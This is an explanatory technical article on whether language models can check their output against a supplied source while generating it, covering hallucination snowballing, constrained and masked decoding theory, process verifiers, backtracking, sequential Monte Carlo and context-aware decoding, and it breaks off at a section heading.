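# Inference-time grounding: can language models check their output against a source while generating it?

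## What it means to check text against a source while writing it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. People often give the model a document to work from, such as a report to summarise or a contract to answer questions about. The answer sometimes contains statements that the document does not support. Researchers call this hallucination, a term that also covers false statements about the world. The usual remedy is to check the finished answer against the document and correct it. Inference-time grounding attempts to do this while the model is still writing ("inference" means running a trained model).

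### The generation loop

The model's input is one long sequence of tokens, made up of the source (the text supplied with the request), the question and any standing instructions. One run of the network over this sequence, a forward pass, yields a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{\exp(u_w)}{\sum_v \exp(u_v)}$$

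Here $u_w$ is the logit of token $w$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary and the opening "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program that runs the network then picks a token, either the most likely one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. It appends the token to the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back into the network for the next forward pass. This decoding loop repeats until the model produces an end marker.

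Ordinary decoding never removes a token. From the second step on, the model predicts each token from both the source and the tokens it has already generated (the prefix).

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, does little to prepare a model to check its text against a source while writing. At each position in a training text, the model predicts the next token, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. The training procedure then discards the prediction and continues from the correct text, which Jurafsky and Martin call teacher forcing. So pretraining scores one token at a time, and the text before each token never includes the model's own mistakes.

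### Supported, and true

One source will serve as the example throughout: "Revenue was 2400 million in 2021 and 3100 million in 2022." A user asks how the company did, and the model might write any of these:

| Output | Relation to the source |
|---|---|
| Revenue reached 3100 million in 2022. | Supported |
| Revenue fell to 2400 million in 2022. | Contradicted |
| Revenue rose in 2022 because of strong exports. | Unsupported addition (the cause) |
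| Revenue grew by 700 million, or 29.2 per cent. | Supported by inference |

The second and third outputs show the two classic kinds of error. In *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) call them intrinsic (the output contradicts the source) and extrinsic (the source neither supports nor contradicts it). The fourth output is harder to classify. Neither 700 nor 29.2 occurs in the source, but both can be calculated from it (3100 − 2400 = 700 and 700 / 2400 ≈ 0.292), so any careful reader would accept the sentence.

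*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a statement *s* as attributable to a passage *P* if a generic hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *s*". This definition allows arithmetic. If a passage gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, a hearer who knows that they make up a trilogy can accept that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The definition also applies to what a sentence means in context, so a reader judging "it grew by 29.2 per cent" must first interpret it as, for example, "revenue grew by 29.2 per cent between 2021 and 2022". In what follows, a supported claim is one that a careful reader would accept as following from the source, and the faithfulness of an output is the degree to which the source supports its claims.

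Factuality, meaning agreement with the world, is different from faithfulness to a source. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a survey of 116 works, opens with an example in which a passage names the previous holder of an office and the question is who holds it today. Copying the name is faithful to the passage but false, while giving the new holder's name is true but not supported by the passage. If the question were who held the office according to the passage, the old name would be the right answer.

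In practice, too, output can be correct without being supported by its source. Li and colleagues review a finding on summarisation that more than half of the entities models had added without support were correct. A strict check for support would remove all of these, though some readers would find them useful background. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave factuality to other measures, such as ratings of source quality, and the question here is likewise limited to whether the given source supports the output.

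Often a search component picks the source rather than a person, as in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Datta, Mitchell and Taly (2023) describe the usual pipeline in *Grounding*, a set of Stanford lecture slides. The system converts the question into a vector, a database returns the stored chunks of text whose vectors are closest, and the model receives the question together with those chunks. Huang separates three decisions: which evidence to seek, which source to trust, and which of the retrieved passages the model uses. A failure in any of them can produce the same wrong answer, but checking the output against the source addresses only the last. For example, if the question is who holds an office and the search returns a page about the former holder, an answer faithful to that page will still name the wrong person.

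### Why attention is not already a check

It is natural to think that a model with the source in its input must be consulting it all the time. In a sense it is. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier positions to the current one. Every token position has a vector of numbers at each layer, its hidden state. In an earlier draft chapter of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, write the output of one attention unit at position $i$ as

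$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The network computes a query $q_i$ from the current position, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ from each position up to and including it; $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position's value gets in the sum. The network then adds the result to the hidden state. For example, if the prefix is "In 2022 revenue was" and attention works as intended, the current query matches the keys around "2022" and "3100" in the source, the values at those positions get large weights, and the token "3100" gets a high logit.

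Attention uses the source this way and often gives the right answer, but it returns a blend of vectors and does not test whether the output agrees with the source. The attention weights always add up to one, so attention still returns a blend when the source contains no reason for the growth in revenue. Other layers use parameters fixed in training to compute outputs that are added to the same hidden state. That vector therefore sums what the model learned in training (its parametric memory) and what it took from the source. The prefix also has keys and values, so if the model has already written that revenue fell to 2400 million in 2022, it can attend to that sentence as readily as to the source that contradicts it.

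Each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so the network encodes the source before any word of the answer exists. Systems normally store the resulting keys and values and reuse them at every later step. New tokens attend to this stored encoding, but nothing re-encodes the source in light of the claim being written. Huang remarks that a position's ability to attend to the whole prefix establishes access to it, "not faithful compression of every fact in it".

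Training may still have built something like a comparison into the weights. Finding out whether it has would require studying model internals.

### Four places for a check

The position of an explicit check determines what information it can use, what it can still change, and who can install it.

| Place | Information available | What it can still change | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the forward pass | Hidden states for source, question and prefix | The scores for the next token | The model's internal activations |
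| In the decoding loop | Next-token scores; source and prefix as text | The next token or, with backtracking, recent ones | Logits at every step, and control of the loop |
| In text the model writes while working | Source and everything written so far, complete claims included | What comes next, and any draft the user has not yet seen | A text interface |
| After the draft | Source and the whole answer | Any part of the answer, including whether to give it | A text interface |

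In the earlier example, the model is likely to continue the prefix "In 2022 revenue was" with "2400". A check inside the forward pass would have to detect the coming mistake in the hidden states and change them before the model produces a word. In the decoding loop, a program could compare the scores for "2400" and "3100" with and without the source in the input, or use a second model to judge which continuation is better supported, and then adjust the odds. In 2023, Datta and colleagues raised an open question about this kind of adjustment: whether FUDGE, a technique that biases each next word towards continuations likely to satisfy a chosen condition, could use groundedness as the condition.

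A model can also write working text before it writes a sentence of the answer, such as copying out the figure for 2022 or writing "3100 − 2400 = 700". This needs no special access and people can read the working, but the same network writes the claim and the check, and may get both wrong in the same way. After the draft is finished, a separate program can split it into claims and compare each with the source. By then, "Revenue was 2400 million in 2022" is a complete statement and easy to refute, but the model may already have written three more sentences that depend on it.

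The first two options are available only to people who run the model themselves or whose provider gives them access to the scores, so users of a text-only interface are limited to the last two.

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of evidence-based text generation, classifies methods that use external evidence by when they obtain it. The system retrieves evidence before writing in 58 per cent of these methods, the user's input already contains it in 20 per cent, and the system searches after drafting in 18 per cent. The other 4 per cent decide during generation what to look up. Retrieving evidence is a separate step from checking text against it, so these shares are only a rough guide to when methods check their text.

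### The case for checking early

The main argument for checking text while writing it is that an error, once written, becomes input for the text that follows. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration. In one of its three tasks, the prompt supplied a source, a list of twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities, and asked whether a series of flights led from one given city to another. The true answer was always no. Across the three tasks, GPT-4 opened with a bare yes or no about 96 per cent of the time, before it had worked anything out. When it had said yes to a route, it went on to justify the answer with flights absent from the list. Asked about such a flight in a fresh session with the same list, it would often reject it. Over all three tasks, GPT-4 recognised 87 per cent of its own false justifications when asked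 about them separately. Its early wrong answers had led it to write false claims that it could often identify as false.

Those models are long out of date, but later experiments isolate the same effect. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words and had them keep a running total of the numbers for the words they received each turn. The researchers then altered the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong. They scored each update on its own, so an inherited wrong total did not count as a new mistake. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of past errors rose, and larger models were no more resistant. Models that reason in writing before they answer did not show the effect.

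In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured how one unsupported claim affects the next in long factual answers, counting a claim as unsupported if a web search did not bear it out. An unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one in the smallest model tested, and 1.71 times as likely in a model of 8 billion parameters. The larger model was still more reliable after either kind of claim. The chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 0.74 in the smallest model to 0.29 in the larger one, which implies a fall from roughly 0.8 to 0.5 after an unsupported one. Narrowing the model's disagreement with a stronger model, only in the stretch between an unsupported claim and the next claim, prevented 21 to 60 per cent of the follow-on errors. The requests included no source, so the result applies to faithfulness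 only by analogy.

Late repair also has drawbacks. It either discards text or rewrites it, and rewriting can damage what was sound. Huang cites a comparison in which one editing system raised support by 12.9 points but kept the draft's original intent in only 16 per cent of cases, while a gentler one gained 8.0 points and kept it in 90 per cent. Labelling a draft as wrong does not cancel its influence either. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, placed failed solutions in the input of eleven reasoning models and saw accuracy drop by 10 to 20 per cent on most tasks, though much less for the strongest models. Telling the models that the draft was incorrect did not restore the lost accuracy. These were mathematics, science, coding and puzzle problems, and a complete wrong solution probably has a stronger effect than a wrong figure in a summary. Still, the finding suggests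 it is better to catch an error before it enters the context, or delete it afterwards, than to leave it there with a warning.

### The case for waiting

Checking text at each token is difficult because an unfinished claim is neither supported nor unsupported. For example, "Revenue grew by 29" can become "29.2 per cent", which is correct, "29 million", which is false, or "29 per cent in Europe", which the source does not address. Even "In 2022 revenue fell", which looks like a contradiction, might continue "short of the board's target". A token-level check therefore has to guess how the sentence will end, and there are formal results on how far such guesses can be trusted.

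Early checks are also liable to be too strict. One that favours words from the source will make "29.2" less likely to appear, because it isn't in the source, even though it is the most useful number in the answer. According to Huang, selecting passages from the source before writing reduces the work of tracing each sentence, but a valid fact can be left out if the selection misses its passage.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares systems that cite sources as they write with systems that add citations to a finished draft. On FEVER, a collection of claims to verify, citing during writing reached 94 per cent on citation correctness but covered only 27 per cent of the citations it should have given, while citing afterwards scored 75 and 74 per cent. On ALCE, a question-answering collection, citing afterwards did better on both measures, with 42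 against 21 per cent for correctness and 75 against 37 per cent for coverage. Almost all the systems ran on the same 8-billion-parameter model, but they differed in more than timing. The study also measured how well systems placed citations, which is easier to postpone than the wording of a claim. Still, the results make it plausible that a system that has to choose citations before the text is complete will cite either sparingly or badly.

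The two cases conflict less when the system checks one claim at a time. It can let the model finish "Revenue fell to 2400 million in 2022", check the sentence before the model writes the next one, and remove it if the source doesn't support it. This requires a pause after every sentence and a checker good enough to accept the figure 29.2 per cent.

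## Theory: what a token-by-token check can guarantee

A check on unfinished text has to account for words that have not been generated yet. Computer scientists have worked out what this requires for formal rules, such as the grammar of a programming language. Their definitions also apply to whether a source supports a text, but many of the guarantees depend on properties that this kind of support lacks.

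### The target distribution

Let $C$ be the set of acceptable outputs, here those in which the source supports every claim. The model gives each complete output $x$ a probability $P(x)$, the product of the next-token probabilities along the way. The ideal is to draw from the target distribution, which is the model's own distribution conditioned on the whole output being acceptable:

$$P(x \mid C) = \frac{P(x)\,\mathbf{1}[x \in C]}{\sum_{y} P(y)\,\mathbf{1}[y \in C]}$$

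The symbol $\mathbf{1}[x \in C]$ equals 1 for acceptable outputs and 0 for all others. Conditioning removes the unacceptable outputs and scales up the rest by a common factor, so if one acceptable output was three times as likely as another, it stays three times as likely. The constraint is global, meaning that it applies to the finished output rather than to any single token.

The simplest way to draw from this distribution is rejection sampling, in which a program generates a whole answer, discards it if it fails the test, and tries again. This method is exact but can be very slow. When Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for database test files in a strict format, only 2 of 500 outputs were valid (*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*).

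To get the same distribution one token at a time, a program has to weight each candidate token by the chance that the text will end acceptably if the model carries on from there. Write $h$ for that chance. The correct probability of the next token $w$ after a prefix $s$ is then

$$P(w \mid s, C) = \frac{P(w \mid s)\,h(sw)}{\sum_v P(v \mid s)\,h(sv)}$$

Masking, the usual shortcut, sets the probability of forbidden next tokens to zero. In effect it replaces $h$ with 1 if any acceptable ending exists and with 0 if none does. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the model can open its answer in two ways:

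| Opening | Model's probability | Chance of ending supported | After masking | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Revenue rose because" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 60% | 14% |
| B: "Revenue rose from" | 0.4 | 0.9 | 40% | 86% |

The model produces a supported answer that starts with A with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and one that starts with B with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Dividing each by their sum, 0.42, shows that 14 per cent of supported answers start with A and 86 per cent with B. Masking leaves the split between openings at 60 to 40, because both can still lead to a supported answer. Even "Revenue rose because" could continue "of something the document does not explain". If the mask then enforces a supported ending, 60 per cent of all answers will start with A and use one of the few unlikely continuations that the document supports.

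*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this happening in a real code-completion model that had to name a PyTorch function for computing the rank of a matrix. The model gave a probability of 57 per cent to `matrix_rank`, which no longer existed in the user's version of PyTorch, 19 per cent to the correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.2 per cent to `matrix_power`, which does something else. Masking made `matrix_power` the most likely output, at 58 per cent. The mask allowed "matrix_" because some valid names begin that way, then blocked "rank", which had 99.6 per cent of the probability at that point. Correct conditioning would have cut the chance of starting with "matrix" from 60 per cent to about half a per cent.

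Computing $h$ would avoid the problem, but Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that no efficient method can do so exactly for every model, under standard assumptions, even when the only rule is that the output must end after a given number of tokens. Their proof uses a model that writes $m$ random bits and treats them as true-or-false values for the variables in a logical formula. If the values make the formula true, the model stops immediately; otherwise it writes one more token first. The chance that it stops immediately is the number of solutions to the formula divided by $2^m$. An efficient way to compute that chance would therefore also count the solutions to any such formula, which is a #P-hard problem with no known efficient method.

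The rule in this proof is trivial, so the difficulty comes from the model, whose next step can depend on everything it has written. The result concerns exact values in the worst case, and a rough estimate is much easier to get. A program could have the model continue each of the two openings twenty times and count the supported endings, which would be enough to tell 0.1 from 0.9. But a single choice would then require generating and checking forty extra continuations.

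### Process verifiers and backtracking

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, set the easier goal of generating any one acceptable output that the model could have produced, ignoring how likely each acceptable output is relative to the others. Their central idea is the process verifier, a function that takes a prefix and returns 1 if some continuation would make the whole output acceptable, and 0 otherwise. It is a perfect version of the mask. They measure efficiency by the number of calls to the model.

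Theorem 1 shows that the task can be hopeless without further help, however simple the rule. Acceptable outputs are strings of $D$ bits with an even number of ones. The model writes the first $D-1$ bits at random and then picks the last bit so that the number of ones is odd. It makes one exception: after a certain secret string of $D-1$ bits, it makes the number even. Calls on other strings reveal nothing about the secret, so an algorithm has to go through the $2^{D-1}$ candidates one at a time. Botta and colleagues give $2^{D-1}$ as the minimum expected number of calls. (Guessing in random order would succeed after about half that many on average, so the constant seems too high by a factor of two, but the growth is exponential either way.)

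A process verifier would not help with this task, because it checks whether an acceptable completion exists, not whether the model can produce one. Every string shorter than $D$ bits has some even completion, so the verifier would return 1 until the last bit, when the model can no longer produce an acceptable one.

In Theorem 2, the difficulty lies in the rule instead. The knapsack problem is to choose, from $D$ whole numbers, some that add up to a given total. An output is a string of $D$ bits that marks the chosen numbers. Checking a finished string only requires adding up those numbers, and the model can be as simple as a series of coin flips. Yet a program that always generated an acceptable string efficiently would solve the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is efficient on all instances. A process verifier would make generation easy, but only by deciding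 at every step whether some of the remaining numbers add up to the remaining sum, which is itself a knapsack problem.

If a perfect verifier exists and the model gives every string some probability, checking each token can take far fewer calls to the model than checking only finished outputs. In Proposition 1, the model writes random bits and the only acceptable output is a string of $D$ zeros. Rejection sampling needs $2^D$ attempts on average, each taking $D$ calls. A program that checks every token needs about two calls per position, or $2D$ in total. For $D = 20$, this is about 40 calls instead of 21 million.

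Proposition 2 shows that the output distribution can still be wrong. Suppose the acceptable outputs are all strings with at least one zero. Seven three-bit strings qualify, and the target distribution gives each a probability of 1/7. The verifier returns 1 for every prefix of one or two bits. If the model has written 11, the verifier forces the last bit to be 0. The model therefore generates 110 with probability 1/4 and each of the other six strings with probability 1/8.

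Botta and colleagues also tested a practical method in which the verifier is a small trained classifier. After each token, the classifier estimates whether the prefix is still sound. If it judges the prefix unsound, the program erases the last few tokens, replaces them with the model's most likely choices, and continues. A quota limits how many times it can do this. The program erases several tokens because the prefix may have gone wrong earlier, or may be so unusual that the model handles it badly.

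In the first experiment, a small transformer had to complete sequences of nested brackets. Starting from prefixes that had led it into error, it succeeded in 33 per cent of cases with ordinary sampling and 92 per cent with up to four backtracks of six tokens each. On 10,000 new prompts of an unusual kind, errors fell less sharply, from 240 to 179. In the second experiment, CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model for code, wrote test cases for a simple Python function. The share of requested cases that were both correct and distinct rose from 66.0 to 71.4 per cent. A perfect rule-based verifier raised it only to 71.9 per cent, so the generator was now the main limit on performance.

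In both experiments, the researchers could write a program that recognises errors exactly and use it to produce reliable training labels. Labelling the first error is much harder in a sentence such as "Revenue fell to 2400 million in 2022" when the source gives 2400 for 2021 and 3100 for 2022. The error could be "fell", "2400" or "2022", depending on what the sentence was meant to report.

### Why support is harder to check than a grammar

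Botta and colleagues deal with formal rules, so applying their definition to sources requires inference. A perfect process verifier for source support would return 1 almost all the time, because later words can negate, correct or attribute almost anything that came before them. The false sentence about revenue, for example, could continue "is how a hasty reader might put it, but the document gives 3100 million". The verifier would therefore accept the false words and reject only the end marker, since the output is unacceptable if it stops there. The model would have to keep writing until it happened to retract the claim.

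Checking one sentence at a time avoids this by requiring the source to support each sentence by the time it ends. Until the sentence ends, the verifier is as permissive as it would be without this requirement. The stricter rule also excludes some good writing, such as a sentence that states a common misreading so that the next can correct it.

The alternative is to estimate $h$, how likely support is, which would separate opening A from opening B. But $h$ depends on the model as well as the source. After "Revenue rose because", one model might write that the document gives no reason, while another might invent a cause such as strong exports. A checker for finished claims doesn't need to know how the model behaves, because whether the source supports a claim doesn't depend on which model wrote it. A program that judges complete sentences well may therefore judge half-sentences badly, and only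 experiments with real checkers can show how badly.

### When the estimate is slightly wrong

Any practical estimate of $h$ will contain errors, and small errors can add up. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem for the value of a prefix, a more general quantity that also covers graded scores. Weighting each token by its exact value gives the target distribution, but with approximate values the result can drift further from the target as the text gets longer.

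Their example uses a model that writes the letters a, b and c at random, with a rule against c. The target is then an even mix of a and b. Suppose the estimate's only error is to overrate every prefix ending in a by 10 per cent. The program now chooses a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4 per cent, instead of 50. The difference is too small to notice over ten letters, but over 10,000 the expected number of a's is 5,238 instead of 5,000. That is nearly five standard deviations out, and the program's distribution hardly overlaps with the target. In general, the distance between the two distributions grows at least in proportion to the error times the square root of the length, until it levels off.

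In a second example, the estimates are right but arrive one token late, so every candidate for the next token gets the same score and the check has no effect. This kind of delay seems likely with factual claims. For example, "Revenue was 2400 million in 2022" contains no error until the year appears.

A late signal is still useful if the program can erase tokens it has already generated. Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, an algorithm that treats generation as a random walk. At each step it either adds a token or erases the last one, with odds that depend on the model's probabilities and the estimated values. They choose the odds so that, in the long run, the walk reaches complete outputs in proportion to their probability under the target distribution, even if the value estimates for unfinished prefixes are inaccurate. They prove that, for a broad class of errors, accuracy no longer falls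 with length. The algorithm needs a correct score for the finished output, so a system that checks source support would still depend on a good final checker.

Backtracking can make a large difference in practice. AdapTrack, a method for code by Li and colleagues, keeps a running estimate of how much of the model's probability after each prefix goes to valid continuations, and backtracks when that estimate falls sharply. They tested it on 419 functions whose names had changed between versions of the TensorFlow software library. One 7-billion-parameter model gave the right new name in 7 per cent of cases without constraints, 18 per cent with masking and 55 per cent with AdapTrack. Masking and AdapTrack used the same model and the same list of permitted names.

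### Carrying several drafts forward

A program can also keep several drafts going at once and shift its effort towards the promising ones. This is sequential Monte Carlo, which Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, apply to code and other formal languages. Each round has three steps:

1. Propose: extend every draft, usually by one token drawn under a mask.
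2. Reweight: multiply each draft's weight by the share of the model's probability that the mask left in place, and by any change in its score from slower checks.
3. Resample: draw a new set of drafts from the old one, with replacement and in proportion to the weights, so that strong drafts multiply and weak ones disappear.

In the invented example with ten drafts, six open with A and four with B. If a checker scores A at 0.1 and B at 0.9, the total weights are 0.6 for A and 3.6 for B. Ten new draws in proportion to these weights contain on average 1.4 copies of A and 8.6 of B, which matches the target of 14 and 86 per cent.

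The share of probability that the mask leaves is informative even without a separate checker. After "matrix_" in the PyTorch example, the mask removed more than 99.5 per cent of the probability. Under sequential Monte Carlo, that draft would keep only about 1/240 of its weight, and a draft that had started with "linalg" would probably replace it.

With ten drafts, Loula and colleagues raised accuracy on translating questions into database queries from 53.1 per cent for the model alone to 62.0 per cent. A grammar mask alone reached 55.9 per cent, and correcting the weights raised that to 59.7. On inferring an agent's goal from its plan, accuracy rose from 6 to 42 per cent, mainly because of a slower check that simulated the plan. Correcting the weights brought modest gains overall. Loula and colleagues suggest that masking may distort formal languages less than ordinary prose, where earlier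 work had found larger effects.

The slower checks could wait for the end of a program line or a query clause instead of running at every token, and they rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token. A source checker could likewise run at the end of each sentence. However, Loula and colleagues assume that once a prefix scores zero, every continuation scores zero too, which holds for source support only if the rule does not let a later sentence make up for an unsupported earlier one. Resampling also only copies what the model has already proposed, so if none of the ten drafts contains the correct figure for 2022, the checker can only choose among wrong ones. The number of drafts needed for a good approximation grows exponentially as the proposals move away from the target.

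### Rules that fit an automaton

Better proposals reduce the number of drafts. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) constructs such proposals for rules that a finite automaton can express. A finite automaton has a fixed list of states, moves from one to another as each token arrives, and accepts the text if it finishes in an approved state.

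A finite automaton can often check output against a JSON schema, which prescribes the fields and data types of a structured record. For a record with one whole-number field, the automaton needs states for the opening brace, the field name, the digits and the closing brace. The current state captures everything about the prefix that affects what can validly follow, so the program doesn't need to store the text itself.

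An ordinary mask checks whether some valid completion exists, however long. A model can therefore keep opening legal new braces until it runs out of tokens. Dang and colleagues work backwards from the token limit and compute, for each number of remaining tokens, the states from which the automaton can still finish. They mask every token that leads to any other state. In a test of JSON function calls, with four drafts, all outputs were valid, compared with 95.3 per cent for the ordinary mask. Each token took 1.10 times as long as in unconstrained generation, compared with 1.08 times for the ordinary mask.

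This mask still treats likely and unlikely completions alike, so a second version of the method approximates $h$ itself. Pachet and Roy note that exact conditioning is feasible when the rule and the model both have bounded memory, but a transformer does not. Dang and colleagues therefore train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler text model with a fixed number of states, to imitate the language model. They combine it with the automaton to compute the chance of a valid ending under this simpler model, then use that chance to guide the real model. With the largest hidden Markov model, four drafts gave 70.5 per cent correct function calls, compared with 69.7 per cent for the ordinary mask with sixteen drafts. Each token took ten times as long as in unconstrained generation.

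None of this checks whether a value is right. A record that gives 2022 revenue as 2400 satisfies the schema, and so does one that gives 3100. A programmer could build the correct figure into the automaton, but would have to know the answer before the model generated anything. Free text is even harder to check because the same claim can be worded in many ways, and checking a figure like "29.2 per cent" against the source may require a calculation.

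In principle, some automaton accepts exactly the outputs that the source supports, because a length limit makes the number of possible outputs finite and any finite list has an automaton that accepts only its items. But to list the supported outputs, someone would have to judge every possible output against the source. Verbatim quotation is a useful exception, because a program can easily index every string that occurs in a document.

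### Is checking beyond a language model?

If the checker is a language model, its own computational limits matter. Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue in *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models* that these limits are severe. They estimate that a forward pass on an input of $N$ tokens, with hidden vectors of length $d$, takes roughly $N^2 d$ operations, whatever the question. They conclude that a model can't carry out a task that needs more operations than that, or check another model's solution to it. Their main example of checking is the travelling salesperson problem, where confirming by brute force that a proposed route through 20 cities is the shortest takes some $10^{17}$ comparisons.

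A fixed amount of computation per token is a real limit, but the paper's conclusion is too strong. The argument rests on the time-hierarchy theorem, which states that computers can solve some problems with more time that they cannot solve with less. This doesn't show that any particular task is one of those problems, or that a model will fail on every instance of one that is. Matrix multiplication, one of the paper's examples, falls within the bound. The schoolbook method takes about $n^3$ steps for two $n$-by-$n$ matrices. A prompt that contains both has at least $2n^2$ tokens, so $N^2$ is at least $4n^4$, which is more than $n^3$.

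Checking an ordinary claim against a passage takes far fewer than $N^2$ operations. Comparing each token of a 20-token claim with each token of a 10,000-token source takes 200,000 comparisons, while $N^2$ is 100 million. Some claims combine two facts from different parts of the source, but a single attention layer already compares every position with all earlier ones. Arithmetic on a few short numbers adds little computation.

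Some sources are harder to check against, such as a contract or logic puzzle with many interlocking conditions, where deciding whether a conclusion follows can be about as hard as the knapsack problem. But a source supports a claim only if a careful reader would accept that it does, so a conclusion that no reader could confirm does not count as supported. The bound on operations therefore does not prevent a model from checking the claims that matter here. Experiments are needed to find out whether a trained network uses its operations for this check.

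A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence, in addition to the limit on its total operations. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) represent a chain of deductions as a path through a network of statements, in which each link is a valid inference. Checking a proposed path requires looking up every link to confirm that it exists. The lookups do not depend on one another, so they can all happen at the same time. Feng and colleagues conclude that a transformer with a constant number of layers can check a chain of any length. Under standard conjectures, however, no such transformer can find a valid path in general.

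This difference may help explain the flight-list experiment of Zhang and colleagues. GPT-4 had to find a path to tell whether a route existed, but it answered with its first word. Checking whether a particular flight is on the list takes only a lookup, and the model often got this right when asked separately.

The proof assumes that the valid links are already in a table, as they are for a list of flights. With prose, most of the difficulty is in deciding whether a single link holds, for example whether "profits were squeezed" follows from a paragraph about rising costs. Feng and colleagues also prove only that a suitable transformer exists, not that training produces one.

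### What written steps add

Writing out intermediate steps relaxes both limits. Each new token adds a forward pass that can read the earlier results, so the number of sequential steps can grow with the length of the text. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this helps, because the operation behind each token stays the same and reasoning models have a limited token budget. The first reason is weak, because a processor also performs only simple operations, and what it can compute depends on how many it carries out. The second is sound for tasks whose number of steps grows exponentially, such as confirming the shortest route by brute force. But checking "Revenue grew by 29.2 per cent" takes only four written steps: find 3100, find 2400, subtract, divide.

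A model still has to learn to write such steps correctly. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) proves that if a learner can master each of $T$ successive token predictions separately, it can master the whole sequence, given training examples that include the intermediate tokens. To keep the chance of any mistake below $\varepsilon$, the theorem requires enough data to bring the error at each position down to $\varepsilon/T$, so longer sequences require greater accuracy at each token. For a 200-token written check with at most a 5 per cent chance of any mistake, the error rate at each token must be one in 4,000.

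## Decoding experiments: comparing predictions made with and without the source

Favouring supported answers correctly would require calculating how likely each candidate token is to lead to one, which is too hard to do exactly. A substitute that takes less computation is to run the model twice at every step, once with the source in the input and once without it, and favour the tokens that the source makes more likely. This method, a form of contrastive decoding, needs no checker and, in its basic form, no training, but it needs access to the logits and roughly doubles the computation per token.

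### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced the basic method, context-aware decoding (CAD). Let $c$ be the source, $x$ the question and $s$ the prefix. The model gives a candidate token $w$ one probability with the source and another without it. If the source makes $w$ more likely, the ratio of the two is greater than 1. CAD raises this ratio to a power $a$ and multiplies the ordinary probability by it:

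$$\tilde p(w) \propto p(w \mid c, x, s)\left(\frac{p(w \mid c, x, s)}{p(w \mid x, s)}\right)^{a}$$

Taking logarithms turns the powers into multiples. A token's log-probability differs from its logit only by a constant that is the same for the whole vocabulary, and softmax cancels such constants. The rule therefore becomes a simple operation on logits:

$$\tilde u_w = (1+a)\,u_w^{\text{with}} - a\,u_w^{\text{without}}$$

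With $a = 0$ this is ordinary decoding. If the source makes no difference to the prediction, the two sets of logits are equal and CAD changes nothing.

Suppose the source gives revenue of 3100 million for 2022, but the model learned a figure of 2900 in training. The prefix is "In 2022 revenue was", and $a$ is 0.5.

| Token | Logit with source | Logit without | Adjusted logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3100 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0 = 3.0 |
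| 2900 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 2.25 |

Ordinary decoding ranks 2900 above 3100, and CAD reverses the order. With only these two candidates, CAD would raise the probability of 3100 from 38 to 68 per cent. The source raises the logit of 3100 by 2.0 and lowers that of 2900 by 0.5, a difference of 2.5 in favour of 3100. Since 3100 is only 0.5 behind under ordinary decoding, any $a$ above 0.2 is enough to put it ahead.

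Shi and colleagues tested CAD on models from four families, with $a = 0.5$ for summaries and $a = 1$ for questions where the source contradicts what the model learned in training. On news summaries by LLaMA-30B, CAD raised an automatic score for factual consistency from 76.8 to 87.8. In one example, an article reported an actor's death without giving his age. Ordinary decoding added that he was 82, and CAD left the age out. Xu (2023) later replicated the news-summary experiments.

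The largest gains came on NQ-Swap, a set of questions paired with documents in which researchers have replaced the answer with another name of the same type. LLaMA-30B gave the replacement in 9.6 per cent of cases with ordinary decoding and 37.7 per cent with CAD. An 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5, trained to follow instructions, rose only from 73.0 to 77.1 per cent. With the original documents, CAD lowered its accuracy from 85.5 to 82.5 per cent. Shi and colleagues attributed this fall to the model having seen those questions in training, but later experiments found similar falls in newer models.

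### What the contrast rewards

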